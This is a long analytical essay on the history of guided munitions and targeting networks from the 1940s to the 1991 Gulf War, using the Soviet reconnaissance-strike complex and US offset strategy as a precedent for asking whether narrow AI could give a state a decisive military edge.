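# The precision-strike revolution as a precedent for narrow AI military advantage

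## The Soviet idea of the reconnaissance-strike complex and the question it raises about AI

The precision-strike revolution is a change in non-nuclear warfare that gathered pace from the 1970s, when the United States began connecting guided weapons to the radars, computers and radio links that find their targets. Soviet military writers called this combination a reconnaissance-strike complex and expected it to transform war. Its first large trial came in January and February 1991, when a US-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait in six weeks and lost very few people.

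That war bears on a current argument about artificial intelligence (AI). Much of the writing on AI and military power concerns a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival can contest it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gathers several such forecasts. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that a temporary lead in AI could become durable. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects a military advantage that would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents. Both have extremely capable systems in mind, and nothing like them existed in 1991. Each machine in the coalition's forces did a narrow job, such as following a spot of laser light or picking out moving vehicles in a radar picture, and people did the rest. If machines like those gave one side a decisive edge, could narrow AI do the same, without anyone building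 a machine that can do most of what people do?

### Weapons, networks and two kinds of AI

A guided munition is a bomb, missile, shell or torpedo that corrects its path towards a target or aim-point after release. In *Six Decades of Guided Munitions and Battle Networks*, the defence analyst Barry Watts (2007) set out to study guided munitions alone but found the category too narrow, because a weapon accurate to within a few metres is wasted unless someone can supply the right aim-point. He therefore widened his subject to include the targeting network (he also calls it a battle network), which is the set of sensors, communications and command posts that find a target and pass its location to a weapon.

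Both halves of the reconnaissance-strike complex existed before the 1970s. Britain directed its fighters with a chain of radars in 1940, and homing torpedoes and radio-guided bombs sank ships in 1943. Watts concedes that a revolution that took six decades could just as readily be called an evolution. He still thinks something large changed, because a war in which most munitions hit is very different from one in which most miss.

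Narrow AI is built for a bounded task, such as recognising vehicles in images. General AI can do most kinds of intellectual work, including planning and tasks it was not built for. The distinction needs some care in military matters because people use "AI" for very different equipment. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) distinguishes among software that guides a weapon over the last stretch to its target (perhaps after the link to its operators has failed), weapons that run a whole engagement by themselves, swarms that act in concert, and tools that support human decisions. Most of these are clearly narrow. A planning aid that runs on a general-purpose language model is a less clear case, and whether it counts as narrow depends on what its users let it do.

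Narrow AI is closer to older guided munitions than it looks. Watts points out that the Sidewinder, an American air-to-air missile already in use over Vietnam, is entirely autonomous once it leaves the launch rail. It doesn't seem like a robot because it has so little freedom and can only chase the aircraft it was fired at. In 2007 Watts asked how soon engineers and armed services would relax such limits. On this view, a munition that searches an area and recognises its own targets is a Sidewinder with more freedom, so the comparison between 1991 and narrow AI is more than a loose analogy. But the similarity doesn't show whether more freedom would bring a gain as large as the one in 1991.

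### An American answer to Soviet tanks

The American programmes of the 1970s began as a response to the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact, which had far more tanks in Europe than NATO. Soviet plans called for these tanks to attack in successive waves, or echelons, so that later waves could advance through any gap the first had made. Robert Tomes writes in *The Cold War Offset Strategy*, published by War on the Rocks, that a single front-line NATO battalion might have faced 120 advancing tanks within half an hour.

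NATO's fallback was to use small nuclear weapons on the battlefield, but by the mid-1970s American planners no longer thought this realistic. *Transformation and Transition* (Van Atta, Cook and colleagues, 2003), a history written for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, gives two reasons. Soviet long-range nuclear forces had grown enough that a nuclear exchange in Europe would probably spread, and European governments seemed unlikely to agree to nuclear use early enough to stop a breakthrough. The Arab-Israeli war of October 1973 added to the alarm. According to Tomes, the two sides lost more armour and artillery than the US Army then had in Europe.

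A planning study for DARPA and the Defense Nuclear Agency, which the strategist Albert Wohlstetter was helping to write up in early 1975, looked to "near zero miss" accuracy as an alternative to nuclear weapons. A nuclear warhead can destroy a bridge or a command post even if it lands well wide, but a conventional warhead may be enough if it hits the target. There was already some evidence for this, since by Watts's figures nearly half of the laser-guided bombs that American aircraft dropped in Southeast Asia in the year from February 1972 were direct hits. The study also sketched a capability that would link guided munitions to advanced sensors, several years before the Soviet version of the idea became well known.

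The best-known attempt to build such a thing was Assault Breaker. It grew partly out of a suggestion that Leland Strom, a radar specialist at DARPA, made in 1975. Strom proposed to treat a column of tanks roughly as air defenders treat a bomber:

1. A radar that can pick out moving objects on the ground finds the column and follows it.
2. A missile flies towards the column, and the radar tracks the missile as well, so that operators can correct its course as the tanks move.
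3. Near the column the missile releases submunitions, small weapons that each steer onto a vehicle in the last moments of flight.

The concept was attractive because of its reach. Without it, NATO troops would have to wait until the tanks came into view, when a company might be fighting a battalion at odds of at least three to one. DARPA asked Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to work out the concept in detail, but failed in its first attempt to get funding. Van Atta and colleagues report that some people in the agency worried that the project developed no advanced technology and only combined things that already existed or soon would. This was a fair description, since the radar, the missile and the submunitions came from separate Army, Air Force and DARPA projects. The new part was making them work as one system.

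William Perry, who ran the Pentagon's research and engineering, established the programme in 1978. He told the Senate that year that he wanted to be able to see every high-value target on the battlefield at any time, hit any target that could be seen, and destroy any target that could be hit. The aim was to offset the Soviet Union's numerical advantage, so people later called the policy the offset strategy. Matching the Soviet Union tank for tank would have meant competing where it was strongest, and Perry thought the United States had a long-term lead in microelectronics and sensors.

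Engineers began testing the components in 1979. Tomes dates a successful demonstration to late 1981, with a moving-target radar, missiles launched from the ground and the air, and submunitions that destroyed tanks some ninety miles away. The demonstration showed on a small scale that the concept worked, but a fielded weapon was still a long way off. DARPA's *Assault Breaker*, the agency's short account, credits the programme with laying the groundwork for an airborne ground-surveillance radar called JSTARS and for a long-range Army missile. The programme also led to a comparison with nuclear weapons. In a November 1982 passage quoted by Watts, *Armed Forces Journal International* claimed that several such missiles could destroy a company of thirteen armoured vehicles, just as one small nuclear weapon could.

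### Ogarkov and the reconnaissance-strike complex

By then Soviet officers had been thinking about such weapons for some years. Andrew Marshall directed the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, a small staff that compares the long-term strength of rival militaries. He recalled that the Soviet General Staff was discussing the threat in its classified journal in the late 1970s. The General Staff even ran exercises that assumed NATO had weapons like Assault Breaker.

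The most prominent of these officers was Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, Chief of the General Staff from 1977 until September 1984. The analyst Mary FitzGerald traces his position in *Marshal Ogarkov on Modern War* (1986) and *Marshal Ogarkov and the New Revolution in Soviet Military Affairs* (1987). On her reading, it started from the limits on using nuclear weapons. After a 1977 speech by the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, Soviet officials consistently held that neither superpower could strike first and escape a devastating reply. Ogarkov wrote in 1983 that only suicides would gamble on a first strike. If nuclear weapons were unusable in practice, a conventional weapon that could serve some of the same purposes became very valuable, and the Americans appeared to be building one.

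In an interview published in May 1984 in *Red Star*, the Soviet armed forces' newspaper, Ogarkov said that new technology would raise the destructive potential of conventional weapons "by at least an order of magnitude" (at least tenfold) and bring them "closer, so to speak," to weapons of mass destruction. *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs*, published by the Washington defence research institute CSBA, uses this translation. People often repeat this claim without the qualifier "so to speak". FitzGerald's translation is stronger, saying that conventional weapons would become almost as effective as weapons of mass destruction.

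When Soviet officers wrote that conventional missiles were approaching nuclear ones, FitzGerald finds, they were comparing the tasks the weapons could perform, the distances they could cover and the targets they could attack. They never claimed that the explosions were alike. One general wrote in 1980 that new conventional weapons could take over many jobs formerly reserved for tactical nuclear ones. Others listed airfields, command posts, communications and even nuclear missiles as targets. A writer in *Red Star* in 1986 thought the conventional weapons better in some respects, since they would not contaminate the ground in front of one's own troops and would spare their users the political complications of using nuclear weapons. They also needed no ranging shots, which made surprise easier to achieve.

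These texts are difficult to use as evidence. FitzGerald warns that Soviet writers often discussed their own doctrine under the guise of describing "American doctrine", so a paragraph on what NATO could do may actually describe what the General Staff wanted. Officers asking for new equipment also had a reason to exaggerate the threat. Most of the weapons were still in development in 1984, so Ogarkov was making a forecast without evidence from combat.

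The Soviet term "reconnaissance-strike complex" meant long-range guided weapons, wide-area sensors and automated command working as one system. CSBA's example of such a sensor is Pave Mover, the American radar from Assault Breaker, so the term at first described something the United States was building. *The Military-Technical Revolution* (Krepinevich, 2002), a Pentagon assessment written in 1992 and published ten years later, summarizes what Soviet and later Russian theorists expected to follow. An army had traditionally fought its way through the enemy's front before it could attack the rear. With a reconnaissance-strike complex, it could attack everything important at nearly the same time, so the front line would no longer matter and the battlefield would contain only "targets" and "non-targets". Warning time would also shrink, and a defender who waited for the first blow might already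 have lost, which made striking first more tempting.

### Why the builders were slower to see it

The United States had guided munitions but was slower than the Soviet Union to conclude that they would change war. *The Impact of Cultural Factors on the US Revolution in Military Affairs*, by the Israeli scholar Dima Adamsky, examines why. In his account, most American officials regarded these munitions as another way to get more out of their existing forces. They asked how to stop Soviet armour in Germany, found a technical answer, and did not ask whether armies would also need new methods and organisations.

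US intelligence was well informed about the Soviet idea. In 1974 the CIA translated a Soviet book on technical progress and the revolution in military affairs, and in the early 1980s its estimates accurately described the reconnaissance-strike complex, including its three parts. Yet in forecasting Soviet military power for the 1980s, US intelligence expected new technology to improve individual systems gradually and did not foresee any combination of technologies that would revolutionise warfare. Senior officials who noticed how worried Moscow was saw a reason to invest further in the systems it feared. Marshall confirms in his foreword to Krepinevich's text that, because the Soviets seemed very concerned, his office thought it useful to increase their concern through such investment.

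Adamsky attributes the blindness to American strategic culture, meaning habits such as treating security as a set of engineering problems and assuming that other countries see the world as Americans do. Watts's history of the US Air Force fits this explanation reasonably well. Laser-guided bombs had been highly effective in 1972, but the service did not centre its air-attack plans on guided munitions until after 1991. Watts attributes the delay to the beliefs of fighter pilots who prized skill in dive-bombing.

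Adamsky reports a serious objection from the military historian Azar Gat. Gat argues that American and NATO planners were developing doctrines for striking deep behind the Soviet front from the 1970s onwards, at the same time as the Soviet theorists, and that they did so specifically to use the new technology. Adamsky accepts the dates but replies that the ideas had not matured, because the planners still thought of the weapons as multiplying existing strength. This reply is only partly convincing, since Perry told the Senate in 1978 that precision weapons could revolutionise warfare, and the 1975 study had already described something close to a reconnaissance-strike complex. Adamsky's case is stronger as a claim about the defence establishment as a whole than about the people who led its research programmes.

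Some of the testimony supporting him also comes from interested parties. A government commission said in 1987 that the Soviets understood the new weapons and the Pentagon did not, but one of its two chairmen was Wohlstetter, who had been campaigning on the point for years. The intelligence forecast is stronger evidence because its writers had no such stake. There may also be a simpler cause besides culture. Soviet officers were the intended targets of Assault Breaker, so they had good reason to think hard about it.

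The Soviet Union understood the weapons but lacked the means to make them. It lagged in microelectronics and computing and tried to obtain both abroad, legally and illegally. For about a decade, it had a more complete theory than the United States, even though the United States had better machines.

### The Pentagon's 1992 assessment

Marshall set out to bring the theory to Washington. In December 1990, as American forces gathered in the Persian Gulf, he asked Andrew Krepinevich, an Army officer on his staff, to think about how competition between militaries might change. They met again on 24 January 1991, a week into the bombing of Iraq, and discussed how to recognise a new blitzkrieg (the fast armoured warfare Germany used to defeat France in 1940). The formal study began that August, and Krepinevich circulated it in July 1992.

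He took over the Soviet term "military-technical revolution" and defined it as a fundamental change in the character and conduct of military operations, brought about by four things in combination:

- **Technological change.** For the revolution under way, Krepinevich put the start at the invention of the transistor and its spread in the 1950s.
- **Military systems.** Someone has to turn the technology into equipment. Reliable missiles, military satellites and the first modern guided munitions arrived in the 1960s and early 1970s.
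- **Operational innovation.** Commanders need new methods of fighting that exploit the equipment. Krepinevich thought this had arrived "at least in part" in the Gulf War, and noted how little anyone had yet written about such methods.
- **Organisational adaptation.** Units, careers and procedures have to change to suit the methods. Here he saw most of the work still to do.

Krepinevich wrote that together these might raise military capabilities by "as much as an order of magnitude or more" over similar forces of the previous ten to twenty years. The phrase echoes Ogarkov, but Ogarkov was talking about the destructive potential of weapons, while Krepinevich meant the capability of whole forces, which depends on a good deal besides weapons. A tenfold gain in destructive potential could easily produce a much smaller gain in overall capability. Both figures were forecasts, not measurements of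 what happened in 1991.

Krepinevich insisted, citing history, that technology alone would not deliver the gain. In the American Civil War both sides had railways, telegraphs and rifled guns, but both were slow to change their tactics, so casualties rose and neither gained much of an edge. Between the world wars every major power had access to the engine, the aeroplane and the radio. Only Germany worked out how to combine them on land, and it dominated land warfare from 1939 to 1942. At sea the United States and Japan both saw what aircraft carriers could do, so both became far more powerful but neither dominated as Germany had. The value of nuclear weapons was so plain that every state with the means and a perceived need began to compete at once. The same kind of invention can therefore give no one an advantage, give one side a large one, or strengthen several sides together, and the outcome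 depends in good part on who finds the right methods first.

Many readers mistakenly thought "military-technical revolution" was about gadgets, so its proponents later renamed it "revolution in military affairs", the term now in general use.

Krepinevich was also more cautious about the Gulf War than many who cite it. He compared it to Cambrai, a battle late in the First World War that gave a glimpse of what massed tanks might do, and said the world had yet to see an event that proved a revolution had taken place, as the fall of France had. In his covering memorandum, released with the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *The Military-Technical Revolution* (1992), Marshall was more confident about the eventual scale of the change. He expected it to be comparable to the arrival of tanks and aircraft, or of nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles, and thought rival complexes would eventually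 duel at long range. He reported surprising agreement among the experts he had consulted, and added that the Gulf War had done much to create it. To the extent that the war persuaded the experts, their agreement is not independent evidence of what the war meant.

### Three claims inside the precedent

Anyone who offers 1991 as a precedent for narrow AI is making three claims at once, and each could be true without the others.

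The claim that the machines were narrow seems the easiest to accept, since a laser-guided bomb plainly cannot plan a campaign. But people supply methods and organisation, which are two of Krepinevich's four elements. Narrow machines may have been enough only because tens of thousands of trained people did the open-ended work. If so, what a country could gain from narrow AI depends on whether it has such people too.

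The precedent holds only if guided munitions and their targeting network were decisive, meaning that they produced much of the coalition's lopsided victory over Iraq. The coalition's better training and the Iraqi army's poor fighting could also explain the result, and the size of the victory doesn't show which advantages mattered.

The precision-strike edge lasted, but Germany's superiority on land, overwhelming in 1940, was largely gone within three years. Krepinevich wrote in 1992 that other states had already begun looking for countermeasures to what they had seen in the Gulf. If rivals can copy or blunt such an advantage quickly, even a decisive one gives its owner only a few years of superiority and perhaps one easy war, much less than the durable lead that Amodei and Aschenbrenner describe.

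## How guided weapons and targeting networks work together

Between launch and impact, the machines of 1991 mostly removed error, and how narrow they were should be judged by that task. Once an unguided bomb is released, nothing corrects for a mistake in aim, a gust of wind or a move by the target. This hardly matters over short times. A round from an American M1 tank covers 3,000 metres in about two seconds, too quickly for another tank to get clear, and Watts thinks the US Army was right to go back to guns after experimenting with tank-fired missiles. Correction matters more for weapons that take longer to arrive, such as the laser-guided bombs used in Vietnam, which fell for about half a minute, or torpedoes, which can run for ten minutes.

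A guided weapon repeatedly measures how far off course it is and moves its fins or rudders to reduce the error. Guidance methods differ mainly in what the weapon measures, which also determines who has to find the target and how the weapon fails.

### Homing on sound and heat

In 1941 German submarines could detect the radar of Allied patrol aircraft and dive, and the weapons those aircraft carried were useless against a submerged boat. The United States responded with the Mark 24, a homing torpedo that the Navy called a mine for secrecy. An aircraft dropped it near where the submarine had dived. Four underwater microphones picked up the noise of the propellers, and a circuit of 21 vacuum tubes steered the torpedo towards the sound. Its developers first met in December 1941, and by May 1943 it had sunk a submarine. In American hands, by Watts's figures, it sank 31 submarines and damaged 15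 in 142 attacks, or about one success in three. That was a good rate for a new weapon, but the sinkings made up only about 4% of Germany's submarine losses. Germany had introduced its own sound-homing torpedo in March 1943, which reportedly sank several merchant ships.

Sound homing fails when the target is too quiet to detect or too fast to catch. The Mark 24 made only 12 knots, which was enough because the standard German submarine managed about 7 knots under water. The first Soviet nuclear submarines could outrun its successor, the Mark 37, and the US Navy had no torpedo fast enough to catch them until the early 1970s. A homing torpedo will also follow a friendly propeller as readily as a hostile one, so the Navy relied on a rule to identify targets. It gave each of its submarines a large area to itself, so that a crew could assume any other submarine there was Soviet.

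Infrared homing works in much the same way, but with heat instead of sound. A Sidewinder missile's seeker detects the hot parts of an aircraft, and the missile steers towards them. With early versions, the pilot had to get behind the target, within 15 to 30 degrees of its tail, and if the target turned, the zone for a good shot shrank and shifted sideways. A later model, the AIM-9L, could home in from any direction, so the pilot only had to point the aircraft's nose at the target and fire within range. The missile still follows heat, so a decoy flare can draw it away.

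### Steering by eye and by laser

Another approach is to have a person watch the target and correct the weapon's path. In September 1943 fifteen German bombers attacked the Italian fleet as it sailed to join the Allies after Italy's surrender. Each carried one Fritz X, a glide bomb that the crew steered by radio while watching it fall. Two of the bombs sank the battleship *Roma*. The bomb could not detect a ship, but because the crew steered it by eye, nobody had to work out the ship's exact position. The crew had to stay within sight of the ship, which ruled out attacks through cloud or in darkness, and jamming the radio link could spoil the attack.

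With a laser-guided bomb, a person still chooses the target and holds a laser beam on it, but the bomb steers itself towards the reflected light. The detector in its nose has four quadrants. If one receives more light than the others, the bomb is pointing slightly off target, and its fins move to correct it. The pilot only had to release the bomb into an imaginary cone above the target. The cone was about 6,000 feet across at 12,000 feet and narrower at lower altitudes.

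Gillespie (2002), in *Precision Guided Munitions*, credits lasers and integrated circuits with a decisive role in making guided weapons possible, but argues that wartime demand and American defence policy also mattered. Cost was another factor. Texas Instruments beat one rival for the contract with a simpler, cheaper kit. The company could therefore afford eight test drops to its rival's four, and the kit's accuracy improved during the tests.

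In the first combat trial, between May and August 1968, aircraft dropped 76 of these bombs and more than half hit directly. In 1969 they dropped 1,601 of the 2,000-pound version, and 61% were direct hits. About 15% failed to guide, and the rest missed by an average of 9.6 feet (about 3 metres). American pilots dive-bombing defended targets in North Vietnam with unguided bombs had typically missed by about 500 feet.

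The Thanh Hoa Bridge, about 70 miles south of Hanoi, is the usual example of the difference guided bombs made. Between 1965 and 1968 American aircraft flew some 870 sorties against it and lost eleven planes without bringing down a span. On 13 May 1972 fourteen F-4 fighters attacked it with 24 laser-guided bombs and 48 unguided ones, and knocked one end of the bridge off its support. The North Vietnamese soon had trucks crossing again, but the railway stayed closed for the rest of the year. The comparison slightly overstates the effect of guidance, because the guided bombs were also much heavier than many of the weapons that had failed. The attack on the Lang Chi power station in June 1972 is clearer evidence of accuracy, because laser-guided bombs destroyed its three generators without breaching the earth dam on which they stood.

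Cloud, smoke and haze interfere with laser guidance, and cloud had prevented its use at Thanh Hoa two weeks before the successful raid. With the first equipment, a second aircraft had to circle the target on a predictable path to keep the laser on it, which near Hanoi put that aircraft at high risk of being shot down. Pods that let an aircraft manoeuvre while holding the beam on the target solved this problem, but the Air Force had only six of them in 1972 and lost two in July. General John Vogt, who commanded the air campaign, planned his daytime raids around protecting the rest. He later recalled that during the eleven-day bombing campaign of December 1972, the weather allowed laser-guided attacks for only one eight-hour period.

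### Steering to a place

Other weapons steer towards a position on the map. They all start with an inertial unit, which senses the weapon's movements and adds them up to estimate its location, but small errors accumulate. By 1970 a good unit's estimate drifted by about a third of a nautical mile an hour, so a cruise missile flying 1,000 nautical miles at 350 knots would arrive nearly a nautical mile off.

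The Tomahawk, a cruise missile launched from ships and submarines, originally corrected navigation drift by terrain matching. At chosen checkpoints, a radar altimeter measured the rise and fall of the ground, and a computer matched the pattern to a stored map to find the missile's position. Near the target, a second system compared an image of the scene below with a stored picture. With both systems, the missile could be as accurate after 1,000 miles as a laser-guided bomb dropped a few miles from its target.

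The method requires terrain that has a distinctive shape and has already been mapped. For targets inside the Soviet Union, the mapping required reconnaissance satellites, and planners typically needed days to prepare a route. The missiles were also expensive, averaging nearly $2 million each by Watts's figures.

Satellite navigation removed most of this preparation. The Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM) is a tail kit that costs about $21,000 and fits onto an ordinary bomb. It navigates using an inertial unit and Global Positioning System (GPS) signals, and needs at least four satellites to fix its position after release. The bomb then flies to coordinates supplied by the crew or a headquarters. Cloud and darkness make no difference, and each bomb can have its own destination. In a 2003 test, one B-2 bomber released 80 JDAMs in under 30 seconds, each with a separate aim-point.

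B-2s first used JDAM guided bombs in combat in 1999, dropping 652 on Serbian targets. Half landed within about 4 metres of the aim-point, compared with 9.6 metres in earlier tests. The improvement came mainly from better target coordinates. The largest source of error in a JDAM attack is uncertainty about where the target is, and B-2 crews corrected most of it by using the aircraft's radar on the way in.

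A JDAM uses target coordinates and a GPS signal. If it loses the signal, its inertial unit guides it alone. Watts found in 2007 that this had reduced accuracy only slightly, although jamming has become a much larger problem in recent wars. Wrong or outdated coordinates are worse, because the basic bomb has no sensor to detect the mistake. A vehicle moving at 25 miles an hour covers almost 37 feet every second, so it may be well outside the reach of the explosion by the time the bomb arrives.

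### What accuracy is worth

The standard measure of accuracy is the circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the aim point within which half of the weapons fall. Watts traces the calculations behind it to a 1939 US Army Air Corps manual. The manual's analysis of bombs dropped between 1927 and 1931 found that the misses followed a bell curve, with bombs landing most densely around the target. Its charts showed how many bombs a commander needed for a given chance of at least one hit.

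Suppose that a weapon destroys its target if it lands within a distance R. The chance that a single weapon does so is:

P = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)^2)

If R equals the CEP, the exponent is 1 and the chance of a hit is one half, which matches the definition of CEP. With n weapons, the chance of at least one hit is 1 − (1 − P)^n. A 90% chance requires n = 3.32 × (CEP/R)^2 weapons, rounded up to a whole number.

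This example sets R at 10 feet, close to the accuracy Watts says a bomb needs to break open a hardened aircraft shelter. With a CEP of 200 feet, each bomb has a 0.17% chance of landing within R, and the attacker needs 1,329 bombs. With a CEP of 10 feet, the chance is 50% and the attacker needs 4. With the 500-foot CEP typical of dive-bombing over North Vietnam, the attacker needs 8,305.

The number of bombs needed is proportional to the square of the CEP, so halving the CEP cuts the number to a quarter, and a twentyfold improvement cuts it roughly four-hundredfold. Only the ratio of R to CEP matters, so doubling a warhead's radius of destruction reduces the number as much as halving the weapon's error. The American planners of 1975 relied on this trade-off when they looked to accuracy as a substitute for nuclear warheads.

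The formula makes several assumptions:

- Misses scatter equally in every direction, and their average falls on the aim-point.
- The target really is at the aim-point.
- Each weapon's error is independent of the others. A bad wind estimate, or one wrong set of coordinates shared by a whole formation, would break this.
- A weapon inside R always destroys the target and a weapon outside it never does.
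- Every weapon works.

The last of these mattered a good deal in Vietnam. Watts puts the CEP of laser-guided bombs at 10 to 15 feet. Even at 15 feet, the formula predicts that 85% would land within 25 feet of the aim-point, but in 1972 and early 1973 a little over two-thirds did. If 15% of the bombs failed to guide, as in 1969, the prediction drops to about 73%, much closer to the actual result. So the simple calculation exaggerates what guidance achieved, but not by nearly enough to change the conclusion. Even if half of all guided bombs had failed, the attacker in the example would have needed about nine bombs instead of four.

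### The kill chain

To hit a target, a military must find it, identify it correctly and get a weapon there before the target moves or finishes its work. The kill chain consists of the steps from finding a target to checking the damage, and each must succeed. The chance that the whole chain works is therefore the product of the chances that each step succeeds, given that the earlier steps have succeeded.

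The table leaves out damage assessment and uses invented numbers. They show how the arithmetic behaves and don't describe any real campaign.

| Case | Find | Identify | Arrive in time | Hit | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided weapon | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.05 | 1.4% |
| Unguided weapon, better finding | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.05 | 2.5% |
| Guided weapon | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 25% |
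| Guided weapon, better finding | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 45% |

When most weapons miss, getting better at finding targets raises the success rate by only about one percentage point. Guidance raises the success rate eighteenfold, and the same improvement in finding targets then adds 20 points. Guidance also makes finding targets the best place for further investment. With guided weapons, the success rate is 25%. Perfect aim would raise it only to 28%, perfect identification to about 32%, perfect timing to 36%, and perfect finding to 50%.

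Watts argues from history that networks alone, without guided munitions, would not have freed armies from having to fire huge quantities of munitions. By 2007 he considered accuracy "largely solved" for most targets. The targets that remained difficult were mobile, fleeting, well protected or deeply buried, and success against most of these depended on how good and how timely the targeting information was. That information came increasingly from the network rather than the weapon.

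The argument holds for the cases he studied, though "solved" needs some qualification. Laser guidance still needed clear air. Long-range accuracy was still very expensive, since a Tomahawk cost about sixty times as much as a complete JDAM. The 0.9 in the table also applies only if nothing shoots the weapon down. Against good air defences, an attacker may have to fire many accurate weapons to get one or two through, which brings back some of the old reliance on numbers.

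Difficulty identifying targets can keep crews from using a weapon's full range. The Sparrow, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, could hit aircraft too far away for the pilot to see. Watts (2006), in a set of briefing slides titled *Six Decades of Guided Munitions*, counts 612 attempts to fire it over Vietnam, with 56 kills, only two of them from beyond visual range. Fragile vacuum-tube electronics explain many of the failures. But crews also held their fire at long range because they couldn't be sure that the aircraft on their radar was not American, a problem that a more reliable missile would not have solved.

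Watts illustrates the complete chain with an example from 7 April 2003, when coalition intelligence received a report that Saddam Hussein, his sons and other Iraqi leaders were meeting in a bunker in Baghdad.

1. Over the next 35 minutes, staff checked the report against other sources and commanders decided to attack.
2. In the same period an agency in the United States worked out precise coordinates, and planners in Saudi Arabia chose the bombs and a B-1B bomber that had just refuelled over western Iraq.
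3. A control aircraft passed the coordinates to the bomber's crew.
4. Twelve minutes later four JDAMs struck, 47 minutes after the original report.

Watts regards this as very nearly the reconnaissance-strike complex of Soviet theory. The one difference he notes is that the Soviets had expected automated command, whereas here people made the decisions at each critical point. The strike also shows that accuracy can do little when the information about the target is wrong. The bombs destroyed the buildings, but American troops captured Saddam alive that December. Either the report of his location was wrong or he had already left, and better guidance would not have helped in either case.

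The network did better two weeks earlier, when a three-day sandstorm hit Iraq. Many Iraqi commanders apparently assumed the storm would hide them from the air and began to move their tanks. JSTARS, the airborne radar that came out of Assault Breaker, tracked the vehicles through the dust, and aircraft above attacked them with JDAMs. These bombs could be used in weather that would have made laser-guided bombs largely ineffective, but they depended on the radar to find the targets.

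Finding targets is a different sort of problem from aiming at them because an army that expects attack will hide and move, while gravity and wind don't adapt to a guidance system. Jasper Welch, a retired Air Force general whose 1996 paper Watts cites, thought that better information could still make each ton of guided weapons about ten times as lethal. His examples were matching warheads to targets more carefully and striking when a target was most valuable or exposed, such as before a missile launcher had fired. Watts agrees about the opportunity but calls it a competition between two sides more than a technical problem with a permanent solution.

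The illustrative table also suggests a limit on what narrow AI could add. Guidance made success eighteen times as likely because unguided weapons so rarely hit. The guided weapon already succeeds 25% of the time, so perfecting every remaining step would only multiply success by four. Another gain as large as the one from guidance is possible only where some step is still very weak, for example if an attacker finds one mobile launcher in fifty. How often that happens depends on the target and the opponent, and can't be worked out from the table's invented numbers.

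### How much the machines did for themselves

Almost every weapon described so far did the same small part of the chain, steering toward a target that a person had already selected. The Mark 24 followed a noise, the laser-guided bomb followed a spot of light, and the JDAM flew to a set of coordinates. None of them could determine whether the target was worth attacking, or detect that a bridge had become useless because its approach road was gone.

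A weapon can be autonomous without being intelligent. A Sidewinder missile guides itself after launch, so the pilot cannot call it off, whereas the operator of a laser-guided bomb can switch off or move the laser during the last seconds of the bomb's fall. But the Sidewinder's pilot makes the important decisions before firing. By then the pilot has found the aircraft, judged it hostile, brought it into the seeker's view and checked the range, so the missile only has to chase it a short distance.

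The Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), which DARPA and the Air Force began developing in its powered form in 1998, was meant to take over more of the chain. Watts explains that a human operator can guide a weapon to a target in view, or study pictures the weapon sends back, but there are too few operators to search for many targets scattered over a wide area. A weapon that could search on its own would need only their approximate locations. In his slides, Watts lists precise attack on imprecisely located targets among the thresholds that guided weapons had yet to cross.

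LOCAAS was a small flying munition with a laser scanner that measured the shape of objects on the ground. Its software compared each shape with a catalogue of targets, including missile launchers, air-defence vehicles and tanks. Van Atta and colleagues describe this method as three-dimensional template matching and trace it to DARPA projects of the mid-1980s. Target recognition now mostly relies on machine learning instead. The designers wanted LOCAAS to fly 100 kilometres and search 50 square kilometres. It would help find and identify targets as well as hit them, but it was still narrow because it would do this only for the listed kinds of target and inside an area that people had chosen.

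Watts reports that the recognition software worked surprisingly well, though the developers had expected it to be the hardest part. In late 2005 the manufacturer's programme manager estimated a price of about $75,000 per weapon, more than double the original goal but far below the cost of a cruise missile. But the Air Force insisted on a data link so that a person could watch the weapon and intervene after release, and by 2007 Watts expected the service to let the project die. He attributes this mainly to a culture in which senior officers did not want to let software decide whether to attack. He cites the Army's decision to drop a similar loitering missile as further evidence, though he admits that cost may have contributed.

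The Air Force's caution can also be read as a reasonable response to the risk of hitting the wrong thing. A Sidewinder pursues one object that a pilot has picked out, but a searching weapon examines everything in its area, and each object is another chance for a mistake. If, for illustration, the software mistook something harmless for a target once in every 100 square kilometres on average, a weapon that searched 50 square kilometres would have about a 40% chance of making at least one such mistake. That risk might be tolerable on a battlefield with no civilians or friendly troops, but not near a town. LOCAAS's error rate in realistic conditions matters more than whether the officers were conservative, but Watts does not give one.

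The data link also gave an enemy something to jam. A weapon that recognises its own targets is attractive partly because it doesn't need a continuous stream of updates. If LOCAAS had to wait for a person's approval, jamming could stop it from attacking. If a person could only veto an attack, jamming would remove the veto, and the weapon would have to either abort the attack or continue without supervision.

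## What guided weapons achieved in the 1991 Gulf War

The coalition bombed Iraq for 43 days from 17 January 1991, with a ground offensive only in the last 100 hours. By the end, the United States had about 1,600 combat aircraft in the region. American and allied crews flew about 40,000 sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft) against ground targets and another 50,000 in support, such as refueling other aircraft or jamming radars. American aircraft dropped about 85% as much weight in bombs per day as they had averaged over Germany and Japan in the Second World War.

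These totals come from GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), the most detailed public assessment of how the weapons performed. GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, audits government programmes for Congress. Its staff studied classified strike records, interviewed 108 pilots, and rated the new weapons much less favourably than the Pentagon and the manufacturers had. The Air Force's supporters responded angrily. Part of the dispute was about facts, but much of it arose because the two sides measured different things.

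### How much of the bombing was guided

Television showed laser-guided bombs flying into air shafts, and many viewers assumed that most of the bombs were guided. In fact more than nine in ten were not. The exact share depends on what one counts:

| What is counted | Guided share |
|---|---|
| Bombs on strategic targets, by number | 5% |
| Bombs on strategic targets, by weight | 8% |
| All American bombs, by number | 4.3% |
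| All American air-delivered munitions, including missiles, by number | 7.6% |

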